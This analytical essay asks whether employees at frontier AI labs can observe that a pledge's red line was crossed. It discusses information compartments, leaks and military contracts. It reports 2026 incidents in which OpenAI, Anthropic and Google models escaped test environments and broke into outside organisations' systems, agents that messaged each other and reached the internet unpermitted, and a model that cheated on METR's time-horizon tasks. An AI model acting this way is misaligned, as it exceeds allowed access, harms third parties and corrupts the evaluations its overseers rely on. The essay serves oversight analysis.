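# Whether AI Lab Employees Can Observe That a Pledge's Red Line Was Crossed

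## Employee red-line pledges and what a trigger requires

An employee red-line pledge is a promise by people who work at an AI company to take a joint action, usually resigning or stopping work, if the company does something they named in advance. The idea comes from the position of researchers at frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. These companies make safety commitments, which help them hire people who worry about the technology. When a company drops a commitment, a researcher who objects can quit, but one departure seldom changes the decision, and it ends any influence the researcher had. Several hundred colleagues who have all made the same promise have more influence, because management can consider the consequences before it decides.

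The red line is the conduct or event that the signers want to prevent, and the trigger is the condition stated in the pledge. The trigger can be the red line itself or only a sign that it was crossed, such as a missing document.

### The proposals so far

The simplest pledge is an agreement to resign if the lab crosses a red line. Employees sign identical texts listing the red lines and tell the employer how many have signed. Identical wording matters because if hundreds of employees privately set their own conditions, management would have to guess which resignations a decision would lead to. An outside party could hold the names, so that the employer learns only the number, and could also decide whether the lab has crossed a line. Giving it that decision may only shift the problem from employees to the outside party, which would then have to find out what happened inside the lab.

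Red lines for a resignation pledge are hard to draw. Resigning can cost a researcher millions of dollars in unvested equity (shares that employees receive only if they stay), so a threat to resign over something small isn't credible. If the signers choose something very grave, the harm may be done before anyone resigns. A lab that takes the pledge seriously also has strong reason to look for a way to proceed that stays just within its wording.

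*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong, uses a different trigger. Each signer would promise to walk away from work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab sign the same statement. The proposal leaves N and K open and suggests seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. "Walking away" could mean taking a holiday or unpaid leave, joining an open walkout, or coming to work but working only on safety. A survey would first look for a version that employees would accept. A website would then collect pledges under real names, keep the names secret until the threshold is reached, and publish a running tally for each lab under a label such as "Org. A".

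Suppose N is 100 and the tallies for three labs stand at 27, 98 and 125. Anyone can see that two labs fall short, and labeling the tallies does no harm, since the condition is the same for every lab. When the last lab reaches 100, every signer can see it and knows that every other signer can too. The design therefore avoids almost all of the information problem, though signers still have to trust the website's operator, and the proposal identifies no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address. But the tally doesn't measure how any lab behaves. The stoppage could start while all seven companies were keeping their promises, and a company could break its own safety policy while its tally was still at 99.

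UK staff at Google DeepMind, who in May 2026 became the first workforce at a frontier AI company to vote to unionise, have discussed something closer to a conventional labour dispute. According to The Guardian, as cited in Garrison Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, they want a commitment not to develop technology whose primary purpose is to injure people, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. If Google refuses, they are considering protests and "research strikes", in which staff would avoid work likely to improve core products such as the AI model Gemini but keep making minor updates so that managers do not notice.

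The trigger for a research strike is fairly easy to observe, because the people who made the demand are waiting for the answer. The strike itself can be harder to observe, because strikers who hide from managers also hide from colleagues, including those who would join if they saw others striking.

Employees could also make pledges individually. The blogger lovkush describes suggesting to an Anthropic researcher, at a house party, that lab staff publish their personal red lines, the things that would make them leave. By lovkush's admittedly shaky recollection, the researcher expected people to just copy out a standard statement, with no consequences. A joint pledge could become equally empty. Its best protection is a trigger definite enough that everyone can tell when a signer should have acted and did not.

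### How far any of this has got

As of November 2026, no group of lab employees appears to have publicly launched a red-line pledge. The agreement to resign is an idea under discussion. The person who proposed the conditional stoppage cannot lead it at present and offers it to anyone willing to take it up. The research strikes do not seem to have happened either. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* quotes Sofia Liguori, who had helped organise staff at DeepMind and had just resigned over its military work, as saying in a late-October interview, "We should have gone on strike this year."

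The documents that lab employees have signed in large numbers are statements rather than pledges. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) has 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. It requests US government support for an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its signers do not commit to any action if the government does not respond.

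The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is the nearest thing to an organisation behind a future pledge. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September 2026, the same week that researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which first ran in The New York Times, the coalition wants to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a November post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that the coalition already supports interested employees and is investigating other models. Neither account mentions a pledge with a trigger. A private one could still exist, because The Irish Times describes employees organising in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and outsiders might never hear of an agreement made there.

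The Astral Codex Ten post sketches how joint action on a red line might work across two companies. In its scenario, OpenAI's management orders researchers to switch to a looped transformer, a model design that is harder to monitor, and argues that Anthropic will otherwise build one first. Organised staff at OpenAI then ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. This condition concerns what a lab does, unlike the signature count. Anthropic's staff could act on it only if they could tell which design their employer was training, and a company has commercial reasons to limit that knowledge to a small group.

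### What a trigger needs

An invented lab makes the requirements easier to see. It has 3,000 staff, and 400 of them have signed a pledge to resign together if the lab does any of the following:

- it continues training a model past a danger threshold without the safeguards that its safety framework requires (a safety framework is a lab's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards);
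- it releases a model without the model's safety report;
- it puts a model to a military use that its own rules forbid.

Twelve people see the evaluation result that settles whether a model has passed the danger threshold.

Any clause works only if the event happens, the signers learn that it happened, and each signer can expect that the others have learned it too.

The first requirement can fail because some broken promises never produce an event. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to an independent ethics board for any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind might build. The board met in 2015 and, as Lovely recounts, never met again. A pledge with "the ethics board stops functioning" as its trigger would have left signers arguing for years about when Google broke the agreement, whereas "the board has not met for twelve months" would have given them a date. The example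 lab's second clause has a smaller problem of the same kind, because signers will disagree about whether giving a new model to fifty chosen customers counts as a release.

The first clause has trouble meeting the second requirement. If the lab had picked its twelve evaluators at random from the staff, they would include 1.6 signers on average, with about an 18 per cent chance of including none. In practice the lab chooses who sees such results, so the true odds could be better or much worse. Even if all twelve evaluators had signed, 388 of the 400 signers would still not know the results.

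Employees do not always hear news about their own company. Google signed Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, in 2021. Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and, according to HR NEWS's summary of her account, learned about the contract only in 2024, when Google fired US employees who had protested against it.

The third requirement comes from the drawbacks of acting alone. A signer who resigns while the others stay gives up the unvested shares, and the lab loses one person out of 3,000. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* notes that researchers in the US on an H-1B visa, which depends on a sponsoring employer, also have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing the job. Suppose that one of the twelve evaluators tells forty friends who have signed. Each of the forty knows that the lab crossed the line, but none of them can tell whether the other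 360 signers have heard. Waiting is a reasonable choice for all forty, and the theory of common knowledge explains why more private messages may not help.

In February 2026, more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter after the Pentagon pressed AI companies to drop limits on military use of their models. The letter, quoted in The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions*, described an attempt to divide the companies that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*: it helps to establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Both remarks concern what people think, but employees acting on a pledge need the same mutual awareness that its red line was crossed, which the company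 may be trying to keep quiet.

### Terms for how a trigger works or fails

Six terms, with examples from the invented lab, make these distinctions exact.

- A fact is *observable* if the signers who must act on it can learn it. All 400 signers can look at the lab's website on release day and see that there is no safety report.
- A fact is *verifiable* if someone can show it to an outsider with evidence that the outsider can check. An evaluator who gives a journalist the signed test record has made the result verifiable, and one who only describes it over the phone has not.
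- A *public event* is one that anyone outside the company can see, or can read about in an official document or a reliable report. The launch of a new model to paying customers is a public event.
- A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the chief executive tells a meeting of the whole staff that training will go on without the safeguards, the decision is common knowledge among the people in the room.
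- A *missed trigger* occurs when the lab crosses the red line and the pledge does not take effect. The lab trains past the threshold, the twelve evaluators say nothing, and nobody resigns.
- A *false trigger* occurs when the pledge takes effect although the lab has not crossed the red line. A signer misreads an internal chart, the rumour spreads, and 400 people resign from a lab that had all its safeguards in place.

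Some facts that employees can observe are hard to prove, and some that could be proved are known to only a few employees. Everyone at the staff meeting heard the chief executive, but without a recording they may be unable to prove to a reporter what was said. If only the evaluators can open a test record, they could prove the result to anyone, but the other signers do not know the record exists. Verifiability also matters inside the company. When a rumour reaches the 388 signers who did not see the evaluation, they are in much the same position as outsiders. They have to decide whether to give up their jobs on a colleague's word, and evidence that would persuade a journalist would persuade them too.

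The example lab's clauses differ most in *relevance*, which is how closely a trigger tracks the red line it stands for. The first clause has the highest possible relevance because training past the threshold without safeguards is exactly what the signers fear, but only twelve people can see the result that decides whether it was triggered. The third clause also names the feared conduct directly, but on classified military work the lab itself may not know what the customer does with the model. Anyone can check whether the safety report in the second clause exists, but that trigger is less relevant because a lab could publish a report on time after training the model recklessly, or miss the deadline for reasons unrelated to safety.

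## Facts known only to small teams inside the lab

In the invented lab, twelve people could see the relevant test result. At a real lab, the number depends on which fact the pledge names and how the company divides access. Hundreds of employees learn some internal facts through their jobs, but only a small group knows others.

### How labs divide access

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting", which limits access to a project's material to employees the company has cleared for that project. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relayed the report, the restrictions covered code, data and even conversations between teams. One project restricted this way was o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers). Chris McKay's *Inside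 OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that only employees cleared for o1 could discuss it in shared office space.

OpenAI's tents were strict at first. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. OpenAI later began to give people access to only the parts they needed. It isn't clear that this makes a crossed red line easier to observe, because more employees know part of what is happening but few know all of it. An engineer cleared for the training code may know that a run is continuing without knowing that the model has passed a danger threshold.

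The aim was to stop rivals copying OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. None of these accounts suggests that OpenAI set up tents to hide broken safety promises, but the tents would hide those too.

Reports from 2026 suggest that OpenAI guarded some information far more closely than other information. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a November Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that most of the company's code sat in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could see details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The company responded that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls. The internal designs of its models are among its best-kept secrets, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI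 researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times.

Reuters found a relatively open research culture at Anthropic too, and there seem to be no reports of the company using the term "tents". But Anthropic does treat model architecture as a special case. When it told employees in October 2026 to share information with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it excluded architectures because it thought details about them were likely to leak.

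Google DeepMind staff don't always learn of leadership decisions before the public does. Demis Hassabis gave up running the lab on 5 August 2026, and most employees learned of it as the news became public, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy*.

Meta physically separates its frontier team. In September 2025 its chief financial officer described TBD Lab, the unit charged with pushing Meta's models to the frontier, as a "few-dozen-people" group, according to *Meta's TBD Lab research unit has 'a few dozen' researchers and engineers* (The Star, 2025). A journalist who visited that month found the team beside Mark Zuckerberg's desk, in an area that requires privileged badge access, according to *I saw Meta's new AI lab* (Sources). If such a team had 36 members and signers were as common there as in the invented lab, about five would have signed, though a team that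 the chief executive recruited personally may well contain fewer signers.

Formal compartments at xAI do not appear in the press. Former employees describe a company where everyone could see that safeguards were missing.

### Five facts and the traces they leave

Labs do not publish who can open which records, so the entries below are mostly inferred from how labs build models. Press reports support some of them.

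| Fact | Who creates the record | Who normally sees it | When | What other staff could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to continue training | Research leaders, in a message or meeting note; the training team, in the run's logs | Those leaders and the people operating the run | The same day | A large job still occupies the computing cluster |
| Whether a safeguard is on | The engineer who changes the code or setting | The team that maintains the safeguard, and anyone who can read that code | At the change, if they look | The model answers requests it used to refuse; alerts stop arriving |
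| Evaluation result | The evaluation team | Evaluators, safety leads and the managers who decide on release | Within days of the test; other staff may wait for a published report | A delayed launch, extra tests, tighter access to the model |
| Compute allocation | Executives and the infrastructure team | Executives see the whole; each team sees its own share | At each planning round | Jobs wait longer; managers refuse requests for chips |
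| Internal deployment | The managers who grant access to the model | Everyone who receives it | At first use | A new model in the company's tools, or the loss of a familiar one |

A decision to continue training is hard to notice because nothing changes. Staff who share the cluster can see that something large is still running. But to act on the invented lab's first clause, a signer also has to know which model it is, that it has passed the threshold and that the required safeguards are missing. Each of those facts may be known to different people. The model's design is even harder to learn, which matters for a condition like the looped transformer in the Astral Codex Ten scenario. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have roughly the same access at Anthropic as its risk assessment teams, but model architecture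 is still off limits to them.

An engineer can switch off a safeguard by changing a setting, without a meeting or a memo. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI employees often modified the sandboxes in which researchers stress-test new models, and that the company did not always check those changes for security problems. A colleague working in such a sandbox might not have known that its protection had weakened. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

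Staff find it easier to notice when a company loosens its safeguards across the board. In 2025 xAI appears to have asked the workers who prepared its training data to sign a document accepting exposure to sexual and violent material. The request made some of them worry about where the company was heading, according to HuffPost Greece's *Αποκάλυψη Washington Post*, which relayed a Washington Post investigation. xAI then loosened its filters on sexual content. A former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. If the trigger for a pledge at xAI had been "the company has no working safety process", many employees could have seen whether it was met, though they might have disagreed about what "working" meant.

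Evaluation results stay with few people even when the company publishes a report about them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites for AI research and internal monitoring for signs that research was accelerating. Staff outside the evaluation team may see only an ambiguous consequence, such as a delayed release. Google delayed its flagship Gemini model by two months in 2026 after internal tests found it behind rivals in areas such as coding. An employee who knew only about the delay could not have told whether the tests had shown the model to be weak or dangerous.

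Compute, the supply of chips and machine time, is different because every team can see part of it. A team knows how many chips it requested and how many it got. It seldom knows the company's total, so it can tell that it is short but not what share of that total it received. Two people told Reuters that limited computing capacity at Google and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left areas such as coding with fewer resources.

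Internal deployment is the most widely visible of these facts, provided that the company gives the model to everyone. In TIME's *How Anthropic Uses Its Own Technology*, an Anthropic employee explained that staff ask Claude to search their documents and summarise their meetings. People who work that way would quickly notice a new model, but they would not necessarily know whether it had met the safety framework's conditions for internal use. A company could also give the model to only one research team, in which case the rest of the staff would notice little.

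A US government framework could make some internal deployments easier to see. Employees must stop using a model once their company shares it with the government for testing, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*. Everyone using the model would lose access on the same day. From this they could infer only that the company had shared the model, and a company might respond by using it internally for longer before sharing it.

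### Two older cases

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, who was then on its board, said on the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that the company had not told the board in advance and that directors learned about the release on Twitter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disputed her recollection of events. If she is right, the people with formal authority over the company knew less about the launch than the engineers preparing it. Directors could question the company, but they had no reason to ask about a product they had not heard of. They found out because the launch was public, and they might have waited much longer if OpenAI had used the model only internally.

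The second case began in July 2023, when OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation never came near 20 per cent.

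The team could see the shortfall because it experienced it directly, while other employees did not. The public learned of it about ten months after the promise. Even the team would have struggled to prove a breach because, according to Fortune's sources, OpenAI had never made clear whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the fourth year. If it meant very little until the fourth year, OpenAI still had time to keep its promise when Leike left.

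A pledge triggered by a breach of this promise would therefore have needed a yearly minimum, a figure for the total, and signers on the Superalignment team, since nobody else was in a position to notice a breach first. The ChatGPT case is less encouraging because the directors weren't expecting anything, so they had no shortfall to notice.

### What leaks, and how soon

Information restricted to small teams still leaks, and reporters have learned a great deal about all five labs from insiders. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution* reports that Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, received about ten emails in his time there because everything ran on Slack. When hundreds of people can read a message, any of them can pass it on, and the company will struggle to identify who did.

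News about contracts and reorganisations becomes public fastest. On a Monday in April 2026, Google signed an agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its AI on classified networks, hours after more than 600 employees had publicly asked it to refuse. The Information reported the deal first, and by Tuesday a DeepMind scientist, Andreas Kirsch, had posted that he felt "incredibly ashamed", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). In August, Reuters had details of DeepMind's all-staff meeting about its change of leadership within about a week of the meeting. The Wall Street Journal obtained the memo announcing a new engineering division at Meta, according to The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*. When dozens of DeepMind staff discussed a contract clause on an internal messaging platform, The Washington Post soon heard about it, according to IBTimes UK's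 *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

Even a quick leak can leave signers unsure what happened. In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, about two weeks earlier, at the end of July. OpenAI then denied doing so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Members of the team presumably knew which account was closer to the truth, but a signer elsewhere in the company had to choose between the newspaper's report and OpenAI's denial.

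Facts about priorities and working practices take longer:

- In April 2026 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of employees at a town hall to move faster. His remarks reached the press in August.
- OpenAI's tents went up in the summer of 2024, and the Financial Times described them a year later.
- xAI's data workers saw the warning document in 2025. The Washington Post's account came after Grok, the company's chatbot, had produced fake nude images of real women in large numbers.

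Some long-running disputes come out only when people leave. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (Irish Times, 2026), a Financial Times report that quoted a former employee, linked departures from OpenAI to the priority the company gave ChatGPT.

Technical secrets can also leak. On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that Astra, then OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Some AI-company employees had been discussing such designs over the summer, so the delay before word got out may have been only weeks or months. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Signers who had pledged to act if their lab built a less monitorable model would have known roughly what to worry about, but not whether Astra met their definition.

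After the leak, OpenAI opened an investigation, asked several employees to unlock their phones, and fired three safety researchers, which may make the next leak slower. The company said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, but all of them denied ever giving confidential information to anyone outside. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said former colleagues were now "afraid to talk to third parties". A small compartment adds to that fear because, if only twelve people know something, the company has only twelve suspects when it leaks. Employees also face legal limits on what they may tell one another.

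In these examples, the facts that leaked within days were ones that a large group had learned together and could explain without technical knowledge. None of the leaks revealed, before the company did, that a model had passed a danger threshold. That could mean that no lab has concealed such a result, or that the people who saw one kept quiet. Counting leaks cannot show which is true, because the count leaves out the secrets that labs kept. A signer can reasonably expect the press to report a signed military contract, but has little evidence that it would report a test result.

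AI search tools may change how far facts spread inside a company. According to a court filing, Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' travel. US agents arrested him in October 2026 on a charge of bugging a conference room. Agents can also search a code repository that was once too tangled for most people to read. A signer could use the same tools to look for signs that a red line was crossed. However, companies now have a stronger reason to restrict access to documents, and they can check who has opened them.

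### Automated research and the number of witnesses

Automation could reduce the number of people who see any one decision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, as rated by its own models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company had earlier that year described human code review as a new bottleneck and outlined a future in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more.

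If an engineer supervises AI agents that write the code, run the tests and summarise the results, colleagues who would once have done that work no longer see it. The engineer may also miss things, since people with more to review spend less time on each item. Agents also leave detailed logs, so the written evidence of a decision could grow even as fewer people read it.

Anthropic's figures describe who leads the work, so they do not measure any of this. A small group of leaders already made decisions such as whether to continue a training run. For a pledge, the effect would matter most in evaluation teams. If the invented lab chose its evaluators at random from the staff and cut their number from twelve to four, the chance that none of them had signed would rise from about 18 per cent to about 56 per cent.

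## Facts the lab itself learns late or never

A signer on the right team can report a crossed red line only if someone at the company has noticed it. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all learned late that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Most of these break-ins happened during tests that should have had no connection to the outside world.

### Break-ins that came to light late

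Suppose the invented lab's pledge also commits signers to resign if one of the lab's models breaks into another organisation's systems. Five cases from 2026 show that such a break-in can go unnoticed for a long time, even though it is a definite event.

| Break-in | When it happened | When the company found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's part in it |
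| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September |
| Anthropic's Claude models enter the systems of three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | 9 September |
| Google's Gemini enters the systems of three companies | May | Late July | 18 September |

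OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's dates for the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives its dates for the three Claude incidents. Most of the Medicare dates come from emails and text messages that an Australian minister released in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out those messages in order.

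A signer inside the company may be able to get an incident disclosed sooner after the lab discovers it, but can do nothing about the delay before discovery. At Anthropic, nearly all of the delay came before discovery. The company took about three months to discover the earliest of its three incidents and another six days to disclose it. Google learned of its incidents after roughly two months and confirmed them about seven weeks later. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the Medicare break-in, and the public heard about it 43 days later. It had emailed the responsible Australian agency two weeks before the announcement, but it used an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody there read the message for almost 36 hours.

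Anthropic's records had contained evidence of its three incidents since they happened. The company began going through old test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The full review covered 141,006 test runs. Before the review, neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, knew that the machines could reach the internet. The two victims that Anthropic could contact had not noticed anything either. So for up to three months, probably nobody could have told a signer that the incidents had happened.

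Even in that review, Anthropic overlooked a set of test sessions, and it discovered the January break-in only after finding them in August, according to Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

It is harder to say when OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face breach, because some staff had clues well before 20 July. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. When OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, the leaders of the response did not know about the agents' message board.

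*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from a talk by OpenAI. On 16 July, the day Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about it without realising that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI found out four days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

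A signer on the May team would have had a real clue, but the break-in it pointed to was still six weeks away. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. A pledge does little about this kind of failure, because it commits signers to act once a line is crossed but doesn't require them to investigate odd behaviour.

Some people at Google did know for the last seven weeks. Irregular, which had also supplied the tests there, notified the relevant labs in late July, its spokesperson told Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. ANI's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities but said nothing in public until The Wall Street Journal asked. Google said the incidents did not warrant disclosure because Gemini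 had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Its vice-president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said the model had "acted appropriately". Signers therefore could not have relied on Google to announce the break-ins.

OpenAI made a similar choice when its agents hijacked a German-language wiki, discussing the incident only after Reuters had reported it. It then said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. By mid-September OpenAI seems to have adopted deadlines. In one of the emails that Information Age describes, an Australian ministerial aide, citing news reports, wrote that OpenAI would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within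 twelve. Such deadlines can make a company disclose sooner once it has discovered an incident, but they do not make it look for incidents.

First disclosures can also be incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the Hugging Face attack and called its findings preliminary. A week later it reported that its models had also used exposed credentials on several other services. The Medicare break-in had already happened by then, but neither of OpenAI's two updates that month mentioned it. Signers who judged the company's record at the end of July would have been working from an incomplete list of incidents.

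People drafting a pledge can allow for some of this in the wording. If signers promise to resign within 30 days of a break-in, their promise over Medicare would have lapsed on 18 July, possibly before anyone at OpenAI knew there was anything to resign over. Counting from the day of disclosure solves that problem but creates a worse one, because it gives the lab a reason not to search its old transcripts. A lab that does search them, as Anthropic did, will find break-ins and trigger the clause, while a lab that never looks will appear to have a clean record.

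Nothing suggests that a manager at any of these companies chose to break into the victims' systems, so the threat of 400 resignations could not have changed that decision. It might have made the companies run their tests more carefully. Anthropic wrote that checking every route to the internet beforehand, and monitoring the logs during the tests, would have helped it find the problem sooner. A clause against running hacking tests while nobody watches the logs would cover a choice that management makes in advance, and the evaluators would know on the day whether the lab had broken it. But the clause would be less relevant, because most tests that nobody watches do no harm.

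### Uses the company cannot see

Google employees made this kind of substitution in April 2026, over military uses of AI that the company might never discover at all.

Google was then negotiating with the Pentagon over the use of its models for classified work. On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees, many of them at DeepMind, sent a letter to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents signed it openly, according to IBTimes UK. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the signers as "deeply concerned about ongoing negotiations". They cited a press report, published by The Information earlier that month, as evidence of those negotiations.

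The Google workers who signed the letter named lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance among the uses they feared. They asked Pichai to refuse every classified use, not just these, because otherwise the harmful ones "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, a republished Washington Post report, quotes the letter.

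The condition "the Pentagon uses Gemini for mass surveillance" could be met for years without any signer finding out. The use would take place on a military network with no connection to the public internet. The people who saw it would work for the customer, and secrecy rules would stop them from telling anyone at Google. Google could not uncover it later by reviewing transcripts, as Anthropic did in its own case, unless the Pentagon shared its records.

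Agreeing to classified work is different because Google's own executives do it, on a particular date, and it leaves a document. It also happens before any of the uses the signers fear, while the company can still refuse. The letter therefore replaced a question about the Pentagon's conduct, which Google staff cannot answer, with one about Google's conduct that at least some of them can answer.

But refusing all classified work also rules out uses that few of the signers would mind, such as translating a repair manual on a classified network. If the letter had been a pledge, it could have taken effect without anyone building a weapon or spying on anybody, which would be a false trigger in the terms used for the invented lab.

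Google had already taken several visible steps towards this point. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles a commitment not to build weapons or surveillance technology. In December it agreed to let the Defense Department use Gemini, and in March 2026 it supplied AI agents to the department's workforce for unclassified work. Any of these could have been an even earlier trigger, but the classified contract was closer to the feared uses, and it was the last step that somebody at Google was certain to know about.

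Anthropic asked for a contract clause against mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon stopped working with it in February. OpenAI signed a classified deal soon afterwards, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was confident that the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. His statement was about the contract's terms. To know whether the Pentagon was following them, employees would need some way to see what happens on the classified network.

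Google did not immediately answer The Washington Post's request for comment on the letter and signed the deal within hours. The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The terms restrict autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but they deny Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to IBTimes UK. Google described the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract. If a pledge's trigger had been "a new classified contract", its signers would have been left arguing over whether an amendment counts, which the wording "Google allows its models on classified networks" would have avoided.

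Staff, like the public, seem to have learned of the deal from The Information's report and the coverage that followed. Andreas Kirsch, the DeepMind scientist who publicly said he was ashamed, told Business Insider he had woken to a "worst-case version" of what employees had feared. The signing was easier to observe than anything on a classified network, but most employees still depended on a leak to learn of it. If Google had amended the contract without a reporter finding out, hundreds of people could have gone on believing the company had not decided.

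What managers told them could have strengthened that belief. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, later wrote that senior management had insisted Google would not sign. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes fighting the deal from inside and titles the section on its conclusion "Google quietly signs the deal". He had also written a framework of red lines and oversight for government AI contracts, which he says was never evaluated. He anticipates the objection that the Pentagon would have refused such terms anyway, and Anthropic's experience lends that objection some support. After the signing, Demis Hassabis, then the head of DeepMind, insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed".

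Turner resigned in June. "At that point, I couldn't stay at Google in good conscience, so I left," he wrote, as quoted in Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*.

In October the BBC reported that several more DeepMind employees had resigned in recent weeks over the military agreements. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* names two of them, Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had worked there for three years. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that Kirsch told the BBC Google seemed to have no veto and "limited visibility into how it's being deployed". Google replied that it reviews such contracts through a consistent process that includes checking them against its acceptable use policies and AI principles.

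Neither Kirsch nor Liguori is quoted as pointing to a particular forbidden use, and IBTimes UK notes that the reporting does not establish that Google's models select targets on their own. The April letter gave reason to expect this. Six months after the signing, the public record did not settle whether anyone had crossed the red lines the employees cared about. Those who left acted on the contract and on Google's lack of control over it. The letter had not committed its signers to act if Google refused, and the resignations that became public came separately, between June and October.

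### Evaluations that give no clear answer

Sometimes everyone can read the test result and still not know whether the model has passed the threshold.

In June 2026 METR published estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

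Suppose the invented lab's danger threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours. The model is well below that threshold on METR's lowest figure and far above it on the other two. The twelve evaluators could agree about everything the model did and still disagree about whether the lab had crossed the red line. If they shared the full results with all 400 signers, the signers could split the same way. Employees who did not want to give up their shares would have a respectable reason to prefer the lowest figure.

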